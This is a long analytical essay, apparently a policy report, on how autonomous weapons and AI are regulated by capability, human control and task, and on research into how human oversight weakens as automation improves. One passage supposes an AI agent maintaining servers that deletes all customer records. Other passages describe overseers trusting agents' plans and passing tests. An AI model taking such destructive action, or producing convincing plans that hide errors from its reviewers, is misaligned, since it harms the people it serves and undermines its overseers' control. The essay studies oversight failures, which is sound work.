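The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and replaced in January 2023. Scharre (2023) annotated the new version in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*. The directive's central clause, which did not change, requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. A person does not have to approve every attack, since the directive also sets out how officials can authorise weapons that attack without such approval.

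An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields it. The exemptions depend on both control and task. They cover semi-autonomous weapons, as well as supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles if they target objects, not people. Two weapons with the same human supervision can therefore go through different procedures because one shoots at missiles and the other at soldiers.

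Capability matters mainly in testing, where the Pentagon has to show that a weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. Officials must review an approved weapon again if engineers substantially change its algorithms, or if commanders want to use it for different missions, targets or surroundings. The 2023 version also requires a weapon to complete its attacks within an area that fits its commander's intentions, as well as within a suitable time. Scharre concludes that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography.

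Another change means that effective control can weaken while formal control stays the same. The 2012 version exempted a supervised defensive weapon from senior review only if people in the same place could shut it down by hand. The 2023 version drops this condition. An operator who supervises a distant weapon over a network is still on the loop, but if the link fails, there may be nobody nearby to switch the weapon off.

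The directive does not apply to mines. A mine attacks whatever triggers it, with no further human intervention, so it might otherwise qualify as an autonomous weapon. Countries regulate mines under separate treaties.

According to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline for the update was 3 September. In mid-August the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, still listed the 2023 version. On 16 September, Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) still cited that version as the department's policy.

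The Pentagon had already revised its separate doctrine on choosing targets in April. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, says that under the doctrine humans initiate actions in current systems, but that it envisages future systems in which AI initiates them while humans monitor. This would move people from in the loop to on the loop. A Pentagon official nevertheless told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. In Congress, Senator Mark Kelly took the opposite approach, adding a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*).

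### Britain, the Red Cross and the UN talks

Britain has moved away from defining autonomous weapons by capability, and in 2024 the government told a House of Lords committee that it did not intend to adopt an official definition. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This involvement can be real-time supervision or limits that people set beforehand. The policy covers the simple radar-hunting drone, which the 2017 definition left out. But the ministry decides what involvement suits the context, so it has about as much discretion as the Pentagon has over "appropriate" judgment.

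The Red Cross defines autonomous weapons by task but recommends rules that involve all three dimensions. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that it wants a binding treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts the rest. A ban on targeting people is a rule about the task. Predictability depends partly on how the machine works and partly on where people use it. The restrictions the Red Cross proposed in 2021 include limits on targets, duration and area, and a requirement for enough human supervision that someone can intervene in time.

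Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. On 5 September 2026 they agreed on a non-binding text that could lead to international rules, according to The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says the text characterises the weapons, affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgment, and restricts weapons that cannot comply.

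The United States, Russia and other countries insisted on changes to the draft. The final version left out references to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, design and development. Of these, predictability and reliability come closest to a standard for how well the machine performs. By Human Rights Watch's account, the remaining text therefore relies mainly on human control and on what the weapon does.

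The treaty's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed such negotiations. About 100 states supported binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The conference instead gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding.

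Anews reports that the UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The Red Cross called it a missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states had backed negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee a month earlier. Every party has to agree to a definition, so a large majority is not enough to adopt one.

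### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act does not cover AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. For civilian AI, it regulates all three dimensions, but in different parts of the law.

Under the EU's AI Act, the task determines which systems are "high-risk". An annex lists uses in eight areas, including screening job applicants, marking exams, assessing creditworthiness and helping judges interpret the law. AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as lifts, can also be high-risk. The list covers a small statistical model that ranks job applicants as well as a large neural network that does the same job.

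The annex has an exception that depends partly on what humans do with a system's output. A system with a listed use can be exempt from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only prepares material for a person's assessment. The exception does not apply if the system profiles people.

Once a system is high-risk, Article 14 regulates the control relationship. Developers must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand its limitations, remain aware that they may trust it too much, reject or reverse its output, and stop it. If a system identifies people from a distance by their faces or other physical features, two competent people must usually confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Organisations that use high-risk systems must also choose overseers with the necessary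 competence, training and authority.

These provisions require much more than a stop button and come close to requiring effective control. But Article 14 does not set a minimum time for a person to consider a decision or a share of errors that overseers must catch, so a regulator would have to judge from the system and its use whether the oversight was good enough.

Rules for the largest general-purpose models depend on capability. A model has "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes this if training the model took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations). The provider must then test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and attack. These duties apply whatever tasks customers give the model.

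Training compute is easier to measure than capability, but it is only a proxy for it. A common rule of thumb estimates a language model's training compute as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model) times the number of tokens (the pieces of text in its training data). A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10²⁴ operations and fall below the threshold. With 17 trillion tokens, it would need about 1.02 × 10²⁵ and exceed the threshold, though the two models might perform almost equally well. The European Commission can therefore designate a model below the threshold, taking into account its benchmark results, level of autonomy, tools and number of users. The provider of a model above the threshold can also argue that the model is an exception.

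Different parts of the Act apply from different dates. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026 and August 2027, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

| Rules | Main dimension | Application date |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses, such as social scoring | Task | 2 February 2025 |
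| Duties for general-purpose models | Capability, for the extra duties on the largest models | 2 August 2025, with enforcement by the Commission from 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk uses listed in the annex | Task, then control under Article 14 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | Task, then control under Article 14 | 2 August 2028 |

The capability rules apply well before Article 14 does, although models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. In 2026, for example, the developer of a very large model already has to test it, while a company that uses AI to screen job applicants does not yet have to meet the Act's human oversight requirements for that system.

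### What each kind of rule misses

Regulators have good reason to regulate a machine by its capability when they cannot predict its tasks. A general-purpose model may have thousands of uses that its developer never considered, and regulators who waited to see them all would act only after some had caused harm. Capability also affects how a machine fails. Military Times reports that Joseph Chapa, a former military officer, told a congressional commission in September 2026 that small changes in input can produce very different output from statistical AI. He wanted policymakers to consider how a system fails in its particular surroundings, not only how autonomous it is.

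But a capability threshold can exempt a simple weapon that chooses its own targets. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that not all autonomous weapons rely on AI, and that a person who activates one may not know exactly what it will hit, when or where. The threshold can also discourage improvements. If better recognition software would bring the radar-hunting drone under stricter rules, its manufacturer has a reason to leave it unable to tell an air-defence radar from an airport radar.

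A rule that requires human control does not have this loophole, because it applies to simple and sophisticated machines alike. It also keeps a person in a position to take responsibility. For people who believe that no machine should decide to kill, control is the dimension that matters, however well the machine performs.

A human can satisfy an oversight rule without being able to prevent harm. Suppose an operator needs ten seconds to recognise that a drone has targeted the wrong radar, but the drone's final dive lasts only six. Even if the abort button works, the operator will press it too late. Requiring human approval can fail in a similar way. If one person supervises twelve drones and each needs a decision every minute, they have an average of five seconds per decision. People miss errors even when they have more time.

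Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the same commission that an approval button alone "does not demonstrate the control". She said AI had cut decision times in Ukraine from hours to minutes, and argued that the person making the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the system's recommendation.

Task rules are useful because the harm a machine can do depends heavily on its job, and because existing laws often regulate the same job when people do it. An army has to distinguish civilians from combatants whether a soldier or a machine chooses the target. An employer has legal duties towards job applicants whether or not software ranks them. Task rules can also exempt harmless machines, so a toaster does not have to meet the same requirements as a weapon just because nobody supervises it.

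A list of regulated tasks leaves out any that its drafters didn't think of. For example, an AI agent that maintains an ordinary company's servers might delete all its customer records without its use counting as high-risk under the EU's annex. Developers can also divide a task so that no single product appears to perform it. One program might combine sensor data, another rank possible targets, and a person approve the first name on the list. A rule that covers only weapons that both select and attack targets by themselves will miss this arrangement, even though software has done most of the selecting. CSIS therefore argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should include the software that selects targets and decides when to strike, as well as the drone that delivers the explosive.

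A more complete rule for the radar-hunting drone would cover any weapon that chooses and attacks targets, limit where and for how long it may search, cap the rate of mistaken identifications, and give its operator enough time to abort. An inspector can check the search limits by reading the drone's settings and orders, but measuring the rate of mistaken identifications requires trials against many kinds of radar. Testing the abort procedure requires real operators working under the time pressure and workload of combat.

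## What happens to human control when the machine becomes more capable?

An operator with a working abort button and enough time to press it may still fail to notice that anything is wrong. This can become more likely as the machine improves. When mistakes are rare, operators who check for them usually find nothing, so they have less reason to keep checking. Their formal control is unchanged, but their effective control is weaker because they are more likely to miss the mistakes the machine still makes.

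The human factors researcher Mica Endsley describes an "automation conundrum" in *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), her review of research on how people oversee automated systems. As designers add autonomy to a system and make it more reliable and robust, its operators become less aware of the situation and less likely to be able to take over when they need to.

The conundrum combines added autonomy, which usually gives the machine more of the work, with greater reliability, which means the machine does its existing work better. If an autopilot becomes more reliable and also flies more of the route, its operators could lose awareness for either reason, and they may also lose skill from flying less. Isolating the effect of capability requires changing how well the machine performs while keeping its job and the human's power to intervene the same.

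### Attention in a flight simulator

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, came close to doing this. They ran two experiments in which 40 people used a flight simulator on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. Participants did a manual tracking task and managed the fuel while an automated routine checked the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. They also had to notice when the routine missed one.

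The researchers varied the routine's reliability, meaning the percentage of malfunctions it detected. Reliability stayed constant, at either a high or a low level, for some participants and alternated between the two levels every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants in the constant group were substantially worse at noticing the routine's failures than those in the alternating group. Parasuraman and his co-authors called this complacency.

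The experiment shows that people with the same job and the same power to intervene can differ in effective control because of how the machine behaves. It does not establish that a better machine makes people less attentive than a worse one, because its main comparison is between steady and changing reliability. Some of the steady routines were consistently poor, and people can apparently get used to those too.

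When participants only had to monitor the routine, they detected its failures very efficiently, and its reliability made no difference. Complacency therefore depended on having other work to do at the same time. Someone who only supervises one machine may stay alert, at least for half an hour, but organisations often automate a task so that its operator can do something else.

### When checking stops paying

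Turning to other work can be sensible when the machine is good. Suppose a missed error costs 1,000, a check costs 5, and a check catches 80% of errors. The machine makes an error in 2% of its decisions, and an upgrade reduces this to 0.5%.

| Per decision | Before the upgrade | After the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Machine's error rate | 2% | 0.5% |
| Expected cost without checking | 20 | 5 |
| Cost of a check | 5 | 5 |
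| Expected cost of errors that the check misses | 4 | 1 |
| Expected cost with checking | 9 | 6 |
| Cheaper choice | Check | Do not check |
| Errors that remain under the cheaper choice | 0.4% | 0.5% |

After the upgrade, checking is no longer worth its cost. Without checks, slightly more errors get through than before, even though the machine makes only a quarter as many. Total expected cost still falls from 9 to 5 because the person saves the cost of checking. If that person also bears the loss from missed errors, checking less is rational.

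Checking pays when the error rate is above a break-even point:

break-even error rate = cost of a check ÷ (share of errors caught × cost of a missed error)

The threshold here is 5 ÷ (0.8 × 1,000), or 0.625%. If the machine's error rate is just above this, the person checks its decisions and about 0.125% remain wrong. If the rate is just below it, the person stops checking and about 0.62% are wrong. A tiny improvement in the machine can therefore multiply the remaining errors by five.

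The calculation changes if someone else bears most of the loss. Suppose a reviewer bears only 50 of the 1,000 that each missed error costs, and customers bear the rest. Even at the original 2% error rate, a check saves the reviewer an expected 0.8 and costs 5. The reviewer stops checking, although each check would save the reviewer and customers a combined net 11 in expectation.

The reviewer also has to know the error rate. Someone who has stopped checking may not learn that a software update has raised it from 0.5% back to 2%. Checking a random tenth of decisions would cost only 0.5 per decision, but the reviewer would find just one error per 2,500 decisions at the lower rate and one per 625 at the higher rate. Telling the two rates apart with any confidence could therefore take thousands of decisions.

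### The better-informed party decides

Economists have studied a similar problem in companies, where managers supervise people who know more than they do. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. For instance, shareholders have limited control over their board of directors, which top executives may dominate. Those executives, in turn, often rubber-stamp projects their divisions propose.

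In Aghion and Tirole's model, a manager and a subordinate can choose among several projects, at least one of which would be disastrous. Neither knows at first which project is which, but each can put effort into finding out. If the manager finds out, she picks the project she likes best. If only the subordinate finds out, the manager accepts his proposal, because choosing blindly might land her with a disastrous project. The subordinate then has real authority, although the manager could have overruled him.

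Let *B* be the manager's profit from her favourite project. She learns which project that is with probability *E*, at a personal cost *g(E)*, and the subordinate learns about the projects with probability *e*. On average, his favourite gives her a fraction *α* of the profit she would get from her own. Her expected payoff is:

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − *g(E)*

The first term covers the cases in which she decides for herself, and the second covers those in which she accepts the subordinate's proposal. She does best to keep investigating until a little more effort costs as much as it gains:

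(1 − *αe*)*B* = *g′(E)*

The left side shrinks as *e* or *α* increases, so the manager investigates less when her subordinate is better informed or when their interests are closer.

Suppose that *α* is 0.8 and that the manager's costs make 1 − *αe* her best choice of *E*. If the subordinate finds out about the projects half the time, the manager finds out 60% of the time, and his proposal decides the outcome in 20% of cases. If he improves to 90%, she finds out only 28% of the time, and his proposal decides the outcome in about 65% of cases. She has the same right to overrule him in both cases, and she is better off with the more capable subordinate.

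A machine can take the subordinate's place in this calculation, with *e* measuring its capability. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate investigates less when his manager is likely to overrule him, whereas a machine's capability depends mainly on its developers. But the manager reasons the same way in both cases.

Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency, as well as capability, among the things that can move real authority to a subordinate. A manager responsible for too many activities has little time to learn about each, so she approves many projects that are not the best available. Urgency similarly limits external members of a thesis jury, who usually have to accept the thesis if they become involved only when it arrives. Someone who supervises twelve drones faces both problems and may have little real authority over some of them.

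### Could a less reliable AI be better?

If people make less effort as their AI improves, an organisation might prefer a worse one. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts Aghion and Tirole's model to examine this possibility. In this version, an AI finds the firm's best option with probability *E*, without any effort. An employee chooses how hard to investigate the options and may prefer one that isn't best for the firm. The firm decides in advance whether the employee or the AI has final authority.

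The employee makes less effort as the AI improves, whoever has authority. In a simple case that Athey and colleagues work through, the employee learns about the options with probability 1 − *βE* if the employee has final authority, but only 1 − *E* if the AI has it. *E* rises as the AI improves, and *β* is the value to the employee of the firm's favourite option, as a fraction of the value of the employee's own favourite. Final authority therefore encourages the employee to investigate, which is one reason to leave it with a person.

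The table below applies their formula to an employee who has final authority. The employee's favourite option is worth 90 to the firm, the firm's favourite is worth 100, and *β* is 0.8.

| How often the AI finds the firm's best option | How often the employee learns about the options | Firm's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100% | 90 |
| 50% | 60% | 74 |
| 80% | 36% | 84 |
| 90% | 28% | 90 |
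| 100% | 20% | 98 |

In this example, an AI that succeeds 80% of the time is worse for the firm than no AI, because when it fails, the employee often has not investigated and nobody has a good option to propose. The firm benefits from the AI only if it succeeds more than 90% of the time. If the best available AI succeeds 80% of the time, the firm should use none, since making it slightly worse would not help. Under other assumptions about how burdensome effort is, the firm could prefer an AI of intermediate quality.

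Athey and colleagues describe two unusual designs based on this logic. An "unreliable AI" has final authority, but the firm deliberately makes it less reliable than it could be so that employees keep working on the cases it cannot solve. An "antagonistic AI" leaves final authority with employees but recommends options they particularly dislike, which gives them a reason to find something better themselves.

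The result holds only if employees' effort is valuable to the firm and depends on the AI's quality. If their goals differ greatly from the firm's, or if they would work almost as hard whatever the AI's quality, the firm always prefers a better AI. The table also assumes that an employee with no AI always learns about the options, which makes the human alternative look unusually good. The model leaves out pay and job design, although rewarding employees for finding the AI's mistakes might be cheaper than making the AI worse. Athey told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) that organisations need to change how they motivate people when AI does part of their job.

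### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* tested this idea on professional recruiters. The experiment varied the quality of the AI but kept the recruiters' job and their right to overrule the AI the same. It is old by AI standards, and its programs only predicted whether a job applicant was good at mathematics.

Dell'Acqua also has his own model, in which a reviewer can follow the AI or check the right answer at a fixed cost. The reviewer checks only when the AI leaves enough doubt. Decisions are therefore perfect if the AI is useless, because the reviewer checks everything, and also if the AI is perfect. In between, some errors get through. Suppose that half the applicants are suitable and a check costs a tenth of the value of a right decision. If the AI alone would be wrong 25% of the time, the reviewer checks 80% of applications and 1%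 of all decisions are wrong. If it would be wrong 12.5% of the time, the reviewer checks 41% and about 1.6% of all decisions are wrong. Errors fall again as the AI approaches perfection.

Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters to each assess 44 applications for a software engineering job, judging only mathematical ability. He built the applications from an OECD survey that had tested people's mathematics, so he knew the right answers. Recruiters assessed the first four applications alone and the next eight with their assigned AI, and learned after each whether they were right. The main results come from the last 32, for which recruiters got no feedback but could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. He excluded 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

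He randomly assigned each recruiter no AI, an AI that was right about 75% of the time, one that was right about 85% of the time, or a "perfect" one that reported the right answer. He told recruiters how accurate their AI was. The figures below are his estimates, adjusted for differences between recruiters.

| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI | | 53% | 74% | 85% |
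| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |
| Right decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy score, from 1 to 10 | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |

When recruiters used the better of the two imperfect programs, they relied on it more and spent about 11 seconds less on each application. These differences are large and unlikely to be due to chance. But the recruiters did not click on noticeably fewer parts of each application, so only one of Dell'Acqua's two measures of effort shows a clear drop.

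The effect on decisions is much less certain. Recruiters with the 75% AI were right only one percentage point more often than those with the 85% AI, a gap that would often arise by chance (p ≈ 0.5). They did better on the ten-point score, which also gives credit for being confident when right and doubtful when wrong, but that difference was borderline (p ≈ 0.05). Dell'Acqua had registered both measures in advance. More experienced recruiters accounted for most of the benefit of the 75% AI. They were more willing to go against the AI's advice, which hurt them when the AI was perfect.

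The behavioural scientist Jason Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same numbers. Recruiters who used the AI that was right 85% of the time were themselves right only about 74% of the time, so on accuracy alone they should have relied on it more. Collins doubts that the accuracy result would replicate, though he is more optimistic about the results for time and effort. He also points out that recruiters read slightly different descriptions of the two programs, a difference that may have mattered more than the percentages. One had been performing "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the other had performed "well" and made "some".

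The averages also allow a rough estimate of how many of the AI's mistakes people corrected, if following the AI means making the decision it recommended. In 100 applications, the 85%-accurate AI would make 15 mistakes. Recruiters apparently corrected about 8 of them and overturned about 18 correct recommendations. With the 75%-accurate AI, they apparently corrected about 24 of 25 mistakes and overturned about 23 correct recommendations. That correction rate is suspiciously high for people who were right only 72% of the time without help, so the averages may not fit together exactly. Still, they suggest that a team can decide about equally well with weaker human control.

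The experiment only partly supports the idea that good AI makes people idle. Athey and colleagues' model implies that people work hardest with no AI, but Dell'Acqua's recruiters spent about as long on an application with no AI as with the 85% AI. They took ten seconds longer with the 75% AI, perhaps because they were comparing its advice with their own judgement.

### Mistakes that are harder to see

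Much of the research on reliance from 2025 and 2026 compares ways of presenting an AI's work rather than AIs of different capability. It therefore gives only indirect evidence about the effects of capability, but it helps explain why people miss errors in fluent, detailed output.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people's ability to oversee AI is declining, and cites several shortcuts they take when overseeing it. Users treat a fluent style or the presence of citations as evidence that an answer is accurate. Experienced programmers who supervise coding agents treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. These shortcuts save time and often work, but a more capable system can write a convincing plan or a well-referenced answer even when it is wrong.

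In the illustration above, this would reduce the share of errors that a check catches. If that share fell from 80% to 40%, the break-even error rate would double to 1.25%. A person might then reasonably stop checking a machine that was wrong 1% of the time, because the machine would make fewer errors and checks would catch a smaller share of them.

More information about an agent's work doesn't always help people oversee it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. Focusing on the record of the agent's reasoning and actions gave participants useful context but could also lead them to justify relying on the agent too much. The researchers then built an interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident in their decisions, but their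 final accuracy did not meaningfully improve. An organisation that judged its oversight by speed or reviewers' confidence would therefore have overestimated the interface's benefit.

Some reliance on AI shows up only when researchers separate the cases the AI gets right from those it gets wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) split 122 low-confidence questions into 46 that the AI had answered correctly and 76 that it had answered incorrectly. Showing people the AI's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right. Where it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant. The paper interprets this difference as overreliance. It is a mild form, because even where the AI was wrong, seeing its answers did not make people less accurate on average.

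People also differ in whether they choose to check less. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants said they adjusted their oversight of AI to the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. One felt in control while deliberately engaging less with tasks that didn't deserve more effort. Another said people who don't use AI tools will fall behind those who do. These accounts fit the checking illustration well.

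Other participants noticed only afterwards that they had let their checking lapse. One said that discovering an AI had cited a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it", and then checked more carefully. People who decide not to check can start again when the stakes rise, but those who drift into not checking may need to see a failure first, and a more capable AI fails visibly less often. An observer may struggle to tell the two groups apart, since the study found no single behaviour that consistently indicated effective oversight.

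### Capability that makes checking easier

Better decisions reduce only the machine's error rate, but other improvements can strengthen human control by making checks cheaper or more effective. Suppose the upgraded machine in the illustration also presents the evidence for each decision so clearly that a check costs 1 instead of 5. The break-even error rate falls to 0.125%, so checking is worthwhile again at an error rate of 0.5%. Only 0.1% of decisions would then be wrong, compared with 0.4% before the upgrade.

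Aghion and Tirole's model has a similar result. When a subordinate gives the manager information that makes it easier for her to investigate, she investigates more and decides more cases herself. But a subordinate whose interests differ from hers may prefer to withhold it, because he would lose real authority by sharing it. Designers can require a machine to provide such information, though they still have to make sure that the information is accurate.

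Whether people rely too much on an AI assistant depends partly on the kind of explanation it gives. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports ten experiments in which people judged whether AI-generated sentences were factually correct. An AI assistant showed different groups different combinations of search results, selected evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores. People who saw only search results and evidence avoided relying on the assistant too much. Those who also saw its confidence scores and verdicts, which make it easier to answer without forming a judgement, relied on it excessively.

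Dividing the work can have a similar benefit. When participants in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* answered parts of a question without seeing the AI's answers, their gains did not show the same gap between questions the AI got right and those it got wrong.

A machine can also flag decisions that it is likely to get wrong. Suppose that the upgraded machine makes 50 errors in 10,000 decisions and flags 500 decisions that include 40 of the errors. A person who checks only those 500 catches 32 errors, leaving 18. The average cost per decision, including checks and missed errors, is about 2, compared with 5 if nobody checks anything. But nobody looks at the other 9,500 decisions, which contain 10 errors.

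In the fact-checking experiments, combining AI and human ratings according to the AI's confidence produced more accurate results than either alone, but showing people the confidence scores contributed to overreliance. A machine's confidence may therefore be more useful for choosing which cases a person should examine than for helping that person decide.

Greater capability can also help people change the outcome once they have noticed a problem. For example, hospital staff have more control over a robot that can follow an instruction such as "take the other corridor, but keep the medicine cold" than over one that can only continue or stop, but they still have to notice that it has chosen the wrong corridor.

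## What happens to people when more of the work is handed over?

Suppose an underwater robot interprets sonar readings while its operator chooses the route, and its owner then lets it choose the route too. The robot now does more tasks, though it reads sonar no more accurately than before. This leaves the operator with less to do, whereas a more reliable robot would leave them with fewer errors to find. To study the effect of handing over work, researchers can automate more stages or functions of a task without changing the automation's reliability, then see how people cope when the automation stops.

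### The work left over

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers who consider human operators unreliable try to eliminate them, but leave them the tasks that nobody knows how to automate. In a chemical plant or a power station, the operators then mostly watch the automatic system and take over if it fails. They must handle the rare, difficult cases without the easy work that used to keep them in practice.

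Bainbridge describes what can go wrong when operators take over from an automated system. An experienced operator moves the output of an industrial process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing above and below the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has been watching an automated process may control it like a beginner. If the output starts to swing, the operator may not know whether the equipment is faulty or their own correction was clumsy. Operators usually take over after something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual.

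Operators can lose knowledge as well, because they easily recall only what they use often. They learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the results. Bainbridge mentions a concern that the automated plants of her time relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack their skills.

Even a skilled operator needs to know what the process has been doing recently. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone responding to a sudden alarm doesn't have that time, and the automation may have hidden the early signs of trouble. If a tank is leaking and an automatic valve keeps refilling it, the level looks normal until the leak exceeds what the valve can supply.

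Skill may take months to fade, but a person can lose track of the current situation in minutes. A trainee who has watched a plant closely all morning may know its current state better than a far more skilled operator just back from holiday. Laboratory experiments usually last a few hours at most, so they reveal more about awareness of the situation than about loss of skill.

Bainbridge argues from earlier research and does not measure how often these problems occur. Some of the research she cites also shows benefits. In one set of experiments, people controlled a single process better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. In another, pilots using an autopilot reported planning more during aircraft emergencies, perhaps because they did not have to fly at the same time. Handing over part of a job can therefore help people concentrate on the rest.

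### Losing track with the power to intervene

Human factors researchers call the difficulty of taking over from automation the *out-of-the-loop performance problem*. "Out of the loop" has a different meaning here than it does for the loop grades, because these operators still have the formal power to intervene. They have lost track of the situation, though, so their effective control is weaker.

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested how people are affected when they hand over more of a decision. Participants did a navigation task involving an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human specialists. Depending on the condition, they decided alone, received recommendations, approved the system's choice, could veto it, or had no part in the decision. Then the expert system failed and they had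 to decide without it.

People who had worked with full automation took longer to decide after the failure than people who had worked by hand. They also understood the situation less well, although they seemed to have taken in the basic information. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the change from making decisions to passively following them. How much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept.

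Participants in that experiment had only one task, so competing work cannot explain the result. In practice, people often use the time that automation saves to do something else. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of driving research, found that drivers who took up other tasks were less aware of their surroundings with either system than when driving manually. Adaptive cruise control manages only speed and distance, so the driver still has to watch the road, while highly automated driving does enough for the driver to look away. How much awareness that driver loses depends partly on what else they do.

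### Combining eighteen experiments

Individual experiments on this problem gave conflicting results, and many were too small to be conclusive. In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey combined 18 of them in a meta-analysis to test whether a higher degree of automation helps people while the automation works but leaves them worse off when it fails. Wickens and his colleagues call this the "lumberjack effect", because taller trees fall harder.

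They first ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation, based on how many stages were automated, which ones, and at what level. They gave manual work rank 0. None of the 18 experiments compared a system with a later stage at a lower level to one with an earlier stage at a higher level, so no such ranking was needed.

Onnasch and her co-authors then ranked the results, counting two conditions as tied unless the difference was statistically significant. They compared this ranking with the ranking by degree of automation using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the two agree completely, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and 0 if there is no overall tendency. For example, an experiment with manual, partly automated and highly automated conditions has three pairs. If more automation goes with better performance in two pairs and worse in one, tau is (2 − 1) ÷ 3, or about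 0.33.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | As the degree of automation rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance on the automated task | 16 | +0.51 | People and machine together do better |
| Workload, as people rate it | 12 | −0.24 | People feel less loaded |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | People know less about what is going on |
| Performance by hand after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 | People do worse |

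The improvement in routine performance is the clearest result. The evidence on workload, awareness and performance after a breakdown is weaker. The results for workload and awareness were only borderline, even with tests that looked only for an effect in the expected direction. Awareness fell in five experiments, rose in two and showed no effect in four. Performance after a breakdown was worse in five of the nine experiments that measured it.

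Tau measures how consistently the results go in one direction, not how large they are. A one-second delay and a crash count equally if both differences are statistically significant. A designer therefore cannot use the averages to judge whether the routine benefit outweighs the harm from a bad recovery. That also depends on how often the automation fails. Suppose that automating the choice of route saves two minutes on a normal mission but adds an hour to a mission in which the automation breaks down. It saves time overall if fewer than one mission in 31 has a breakdown, but time is an inadequate measure if the vehicle could sink during the extra hour.

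### Why choosing the action matters

The trade-off looked much stronger in six experiments that compared automation of information with automation that also helped choose or carry out an action. Average tau was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. Only two of the six experiments appear to have contributed to the −0.90 figure, so it is weaker evidence than its size suggests. Onnasch and Manzey worked on both, so independent replication would be valuable.

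People remember things better if they produce them themselves, which psychologists call the *generation effect*. In *Human-Automation Interaction Research* by Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues (2013), Wickens applies this to automation, noting that people have a poorer memory of actions they did not generate. A doctor who receives an automated diagnosis still has to work out what it means for the treatment. If the software also recommends a drug and a dose, the doctor can approve them without thinking through the alternatives, and may then be less prepared to choose the next dose if the software stops working.

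Automating information can still be dangerous, since a radar system's mistake can lead a pilot to fire. The meta-analysis measured how well people did a job by hand after the automation had broken down completely, not whether they noticed when a working system gave them the wrong information.

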